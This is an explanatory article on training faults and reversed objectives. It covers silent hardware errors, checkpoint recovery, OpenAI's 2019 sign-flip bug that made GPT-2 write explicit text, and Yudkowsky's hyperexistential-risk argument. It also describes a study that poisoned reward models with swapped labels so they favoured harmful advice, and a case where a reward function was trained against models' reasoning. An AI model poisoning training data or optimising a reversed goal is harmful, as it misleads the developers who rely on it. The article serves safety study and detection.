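Repeating only the steps that look suspicious takes less computation. In the 2026 fault-injection study, the software checked for signs of a harmful update and recalculated the latest step when it found one. This limited the damage in models with up to 1.3 billion weights. The method suits faults that come and go, but it can't correct errors too small for the software to detect.

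### Checkpoints and hot-swapping

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights and the other data needed to resume training. When a machine fails, engineers usually replace it and restart the whole job from the latest checkpoint. At 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure of some kind every 18 minutes and restarts that take up to 10 minutes. A 10-minute restart leaves 8 minutes in every 18 for training, or 44%. The computers also have to repeat any steps since the last checkpoint. If they save a checkpoint every 100 steps and each step takes 20 seconds, each failure loses almost 17 minutes of work on average.

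Meta's solution is to restart only the replica that contains the failed machine while the others continue. This cuts the delay to 3 minutes and raises the share of time spent training to 80%.

*PHOENIX* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) describes hot-swapping, a way to replace a failed machine without stopping the training job. At every step, each machine copies its data to ordinary memory and sends part of it to a neighbour. When a machine fails, a spare takes over and gets the missing data from the others. In tests on up to 512 GPUs, the swap took less than 40 seconds, compared with about 150 seconds for a normal restart, and the copying didn't noticeably slow training. Hot-swapping's main drawbacks are that it needs extra memory and spare machines.

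PHOENIX saves more time when the last checkpoint is old. In one simulated failure, it recovered in about 30 seconds. A normal restart would have taken 150 seconds, plus about 82 minutes to repeat 2,366 lost steps.

PHOENIX doesn't handle silent corruption, and its frequent copies would not help, because a copy made one step ago already contains any error from an earlier step. If a fault corrupts the weights at step 40,000 and nobody notices until step 60,000, engineers have to find a checkpoint from before the fault and repeat 20,000 steps. At 20 seconds each, this takes more than four and a half days. If training is deterministic, they can find out when the corruption began by replaying the steps between two checkpoints on healthy machines and checking whether the weights match, but this takes as much computing as the original steps.

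### Could corrupted training change a finished model's behaviour?

Hardware errors can change the weights of a finished model, and in the fine-tuning experiment they ruined one. That model would have failed any basic test before release, but a model with less obvious damage might pass.

The other models in that experiment were not noticeably worse than the one trained on the healthy machine, although many answered some questions differently. Ma and colleagues compared these differences with the effect of reordering the training data, which changed 6.7% of the answers on the question set where one model scored 0%. Except in the model that scored 0%, the hardware errors changed no more answers than the reordering did. This suggests that most silent errors matter about as much as other random choices in training.

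But the experiment measured only accuracy and agreement on multiple-choice questions. It did not test, for example, whether a model had become more willing to help with dangerous requests or had lost a rarely needed skill. The comparisons of longer training runs covered only losses, gradients and weights. An error that damaged a few weights used for one narrow task might barely affect the average loss.

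It would also be hard to prove that an error had caused some odd behaviour in a released model. The only direct way to find out what the model would have done without the error is to train it again on healthy machines. Even then, a different result would be convincing only if the training was deterministic, because ordinary rounding differences can also change the weights.

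## A reversed sign in a training objective

In 2019, OpenAI was training a language model to write cheerful text when a programming error reversed the sign of the number that training was meant to increase. The model learned to write sexually explicit text instead. No hardware failed and no stored data changed, so error-correcting memory and checksums would not have detected the error. But a computer stores a number's sign in a single bit, so a bit flip could in principle also reverse a goal. In 2017, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that designers should keep powerful AI systems well away from goals that one such error could reverse.

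### A night of training

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes the incident in one paragraph near the end. The researchers were training a version of GPT-2 with 774 million weights to continue excerpts from books. Human raters read four continuations of an excerpt and picked the most positive and happy one. The researchers used these choices to train a second network, called a reward model, to predict how much people will like a text. They then used reinforcement learning to adjust GPT-2 so that its continuations would earn higher scores from the reward model.

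The researchers instructed raters to rate sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative, even if it was cheerful. Somebody reorganised the code and introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. The model quickly learned to write only explicit text, however innocent the excerpt. The researchers were asleep and found the problem only after training had finished.

OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output". The output was bad as judged by the raters' instructions, which covered only the style of short fiction.

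### A wrong number and a reversed goal

Suppose a delivery program compares 1,000 routes, from 10 to 200 km long, and picks the shortest. If a bit flip changes the shortest length from 10 km to 74 km, the program picks the second-best route, which may be only 1 km longer. An unlucky flip could make a 136 km route look like 8 km, and the program would pick it. But if a programmer puts a minus sign in front of every length, the program picks the 200 km route every time.

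A reversed objective makes a system good at the opposite of its task, whereas an error in an ordinary value usually makes it worse at the task. Improving a program with a reversed objective therefore makes the failure worse. If a route planner is meant to minimize distance but maximizes it instead, and it searches a million routes of which the longest is 900 km, it will choose that one.

### Why the text stayed fluent

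A model that only tries to please a reward model can end up writing nonsense that happens to score well. In one of Ziegler and colleagues' experiments, it produced strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". To prevent this, they subtracted a penalty from the score:

*R* = *r* − β log(π/ρ).

Here *r* is the reward model's score, π is the probability the model in training gives to the text, and ρ is the probability the original model gave to it. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. Gibberish is very unlikely under the original model, so a model that learns to write it receives a large penalty. The researchers asked raters to judge only style and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

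The bug reversed the sign of the penalty as well as the reward. The table uses invented scores for three kinds of text to show why that mattered. The last column gives the text that training would favour.

| Objective | Cheerful (*r* = 2, penalty 1) | Explicit (*r* = −3, penalty 1) | Gibberish (*r* = 0, penalty 10) | Favoured text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended: *r* − penalty | 1 | −4 | −10 | Cheerful |
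| Whole sum reversed: −(*r* − penalty) | −1 | 4 | 10 | Gibberish |
| Penalty reversed too: −(*r* + penalty) | −3 | 2 | −10 | Explicit |

Reversing the whole sum turns the penalty into a bonus for straying from natural language. A second reversal, inside the brackets, turns it back into a penalty, but the raters' preferences stay reversed. This reading assumes the first reversal applied to all of *R*. If it had applied only to *r*, the penalty would have kept the text fluent without a second error.

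OpenAI has not published the faulty code. In *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, an online author called Writer reconstructs the double reversal the same way and guesses that somebody deleted one minus sign.

The raters could have made things worse. In some of the experiments, the researchers kept collecting ratings during training and used them to update the reward model. If they did so in this run, each rejection of an explicit text would have made the reward model better at recognising such texts and, because the sign was reversed, better at training the language model to write them.

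### The argument for separation

In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) considered how artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical machine that could match people at most tasks, might lead to outcomes worse than quickly killing everyone. He called this "hyperexistential risk". He argued that a system built to maximise *V*, a function that exactly describes human values by scoring every possible outcome, is almost identical to one that maximises −*V*. The second system would seek the outcomes people most want to avoid. He gave the example of a cosmic ray flipping the sign in a badly designed system. An extortionist could also use an explicit *V* to find the most effective threat.

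Yudkowsky thought that any system able to save the world would be a small change away from one able to destroy it. Designers therefore can't keep a powerful system far from every disaster. They have to prevent the changes that would lead to one, much as the makers of a calculator prevent it from answering −34 to 17 + 17. He argued that fates worse than death are different because very few goals lead to them, and most badly chosen goals would merely kill people. Designers can avoid those few goals and any goals close to them, and the outcomes are so terrible that this is worth doing even if the risk is tiny.

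### A decoy, and leaving the worst outcomes out

Yudkowsky first considered having designers add a decoy term *W* that ranks some harmless event, such as a particular code written on a piece of paper, as the worst possible outcome. If the sign of *V* + *W* flipped, the system would fill the universe with pieces of paper and have no reason to torture anyone.

He thought the decoy would fail because a system that could revise its own goals would have a reason to remove it. The strange event would be likely only because it appeared in the system's goals, so deleting *W* would be the best way to prevent it. A partial fix is to choose an event that people don't care about but that happens occasionally anyway, and to give it so little weight that the system spends little effort preventing it.

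Whether the decoy works also depends on which sign flips. Suppose *V* ranges from −100 to 100 and the decoy paper scores −1,000. If the whole sum is reversed, the paper scores 1,000 and the system makes paper. If only *V* is reversed, the paper still scores −1,000 while the worst outcome scores 100, so the system pursues the worst outcome. OpenAI's bug was of this second kind, because it reversed the raters' preferences but left the penalty working.

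Yudkowsky preferred to leave the information out altogether. Without being given a complete description of human values, an early AGI would do limited tasks and avoid side effects its operators had not approved. If it learned from examples, people would label both death and anything worse as "bad". A reversed sign would then make the AGI pursue bad outcomes in general rather than the worst ones.

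Readers raised two objections in the comments on Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, a copy of the same article. The first was that a system that didn't distinguish death from something worse wouldn't care which it chose. The second was that people can hardly teach a system what they value without also teaching it what they don't. For example, to learn that somebody values being free of pain, the system has to compare that with being in pain.

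OpenAI's experiment supports the second objection. Under the procedure in the paper, raters chose the best of four texts and never marked the worst. The reward model can still learn to rank explicit texts below gloomy ones, because raters will sometimes choose a gloomy text over three gloomier ones but should never choose an explicit one. The bug may date from an earlier version in which raters scored texts from 1 to 10, which would have supplied this ranking directly. Giving all bad texts the same label would have removed the ranking, but then the reward model could not have steered GPT-2 from very bad text towards slightly bad text.

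### How likely is a complete reversal?

The OpenAI incident revived the argument in a forum discussion, *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*. One participant replied that a system trained from scratch on the reversed goal would most likely learn nothing useful, which had happened many times in the participant's own work, and that people would switch it off if it did learn. This participant put the chance of such a system killing everyone before anybody noticed at under one in a million, and saw a real danger only if engineers inserted a goal into an already very capable machine. Another pointed out that one wrong sign would produce the worst outcome only if everything else, including the description of human values, were nearly perfect.

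Others were less reassured because the mistake had already happened once at a major AI company, and they thought an extra hour spent reading the code might have prevented it. They also thought a one-in-a-million chance was too high for an outcome this bad. Both sides expected the bug to happen again, and they disagreed mainly about whether people would always catch it in time.

Current language models don't store their goals in a single signed number that a bit flip could reverse. A bit flip in a weight rarely ruins a model, and when it does, the model tends to write nonsense. A finished chatbot normally doesn't include the reward function used to train it, so a bit flip in the chatbot can't reverse that function. During training, a hardware error in one reward value would normally affect only one step, while a wrong sign in the program affects every step.

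Developers also monitor training far more closely than OpenAI did that night, but monitoring can miss errors in how a program calculates rewards. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that did not involve a reversed sign. It exposed about 8% of the models' written reasoning to the reward function and went unnoticed through three models.

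No developer appears to have publicly reported in 2025 or 2026 another accidental reversal like OpenAI's. Companies publish few details of failed training runs, so the lack of reports is weak evidence about how often such reversals happen.

### Swapped labels in a reward model

A reward model does have a sign that people can get wrong. It learns from pairs of answers, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected", and training reduces the loss

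−log σ(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected)),

where σ turns the difference between the scores into a probability. If a good answer scores 2 points more than a bad one, the loss is 0.13. Swapping the labels changes the difference to −2 and the loss to 2.13, so training pushes the model to prefer the bad answer.

Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, swapped the labels deliberately. They took two leading reward models, which their developers had trained on 26 million pairs, and trained them further on 1,000 pairs from a single field, either medicine or finance. They labelled the harmful advice in each pair "chosen". They then tested the models on pairs from other fields, such as law, sport and home safety.

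One of the models originally never preferred the harmful advice. After the medical training, it preferred harmful advice in 86% of pairs from the other fields, and after the financial training, in 97%. The researchers trained another copy to prefer the politer of two sound medical answers, to check whether any narrow training would have this effect. That copy preferred harmful advice in about 10% of all test pairs.

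The extra training only partly reversed the model's scores. Before it, sound advice scored 37 points more than harmful advice on average. Afterwards, harmful advice scored only about 3 points more. On open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, the two altered versions scored the harmful answer higher in 17% and 37% of pairs. This is some way from the exact −*V* in Yudkowsky's argument, but a model that scores harmful medical and legal advice above sound advice would still be dangerous to use for training another model.

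A standard test might not have revealed the change. The model's overall score on RewardBench 2, a common benchmark for reward models, fell from 83.8% to about 79%, which was still higher than the other model's unaltered score. Even the benchmark's safety score fell only from 96.3% to 89.8% or 85.3%.

Language models trained on the same 1,000 pairs changed less than the reward model. One favoured the harmful answer in 25% of pairs before training and in 54% to 71% afterwards, depending on the training method. Accidentally swapping one batch of labels may therefore do more harm in the reward model, and any model trained with it can then learn the wrong preference.

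### Steering the wrong way

Engineers can also change a model's behaviour while it runs by adding a steering vector, which is a list of numbers, to its intermediate values. To make one for truthfulness, they average the values that truthful texts produce and subtract the average for untruthful texts. Adding this vector should make the model more truthful, and subtracting it should do the opposite.

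Sometimes the effect is the opposite even without a programming error. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) found vectors that were good at detecting a concept in a text but suppressed that concept when added to the model. This happened in three models and for five concepts. The researchers then checked how adding a vector changed values later in the network, and flipped the vector's sign if those values moved away from the concept. This improved the results in 27 of 30 experiments, by between 0.9% and 138%.

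A correct sign on average doesn't guarantee the right effect on every input. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested steering vectors made from seven types of prompt. All seven types worked in the intended direction on average, but often had the opposite effect on individual examples.

### Checking the sign

A reversed sign is easy to detect by testing the reward function on pairs of examples whose correct ranking everybody agrees on. A function that normally ranks 18 of 20 such pairs correctly would get about 2 right if its sign were reversed. The test has to use the final number that the training program receives, because OpenAI's reward model could have been working correctly while the code around it reversed the result.

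The choice of examples also matters. In the table of invented scores, the doubly reversed objective still ranks cheerful text above gibberish, so it would pass a test that used only those two. Adding a fluent but explicit text would expose the error. For a reward model, the examples should also cover each field separately, because an average over many tasks can hide a reversal in one.

To detect a reversed sign, somebody has to read the outputs, or a separate program has to score them. The reward rises during training even when its sign is reversed, because training increases whatever number the program calculates. Ziegler and colleagues trained on 2 million continuations in batches of 1,024, or about 1,950 batches. A pause to read samples after the first 20 batches would have come about 1% of the way through the run, and later pauses could have caught the change if it was not yet visible.

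The researchers suggested a version of the Andon cord, which workers in Toyota's factories can pull to stop the production line. With one, any rater who saw something badly wrong could have stopped the training while the researchers slept.
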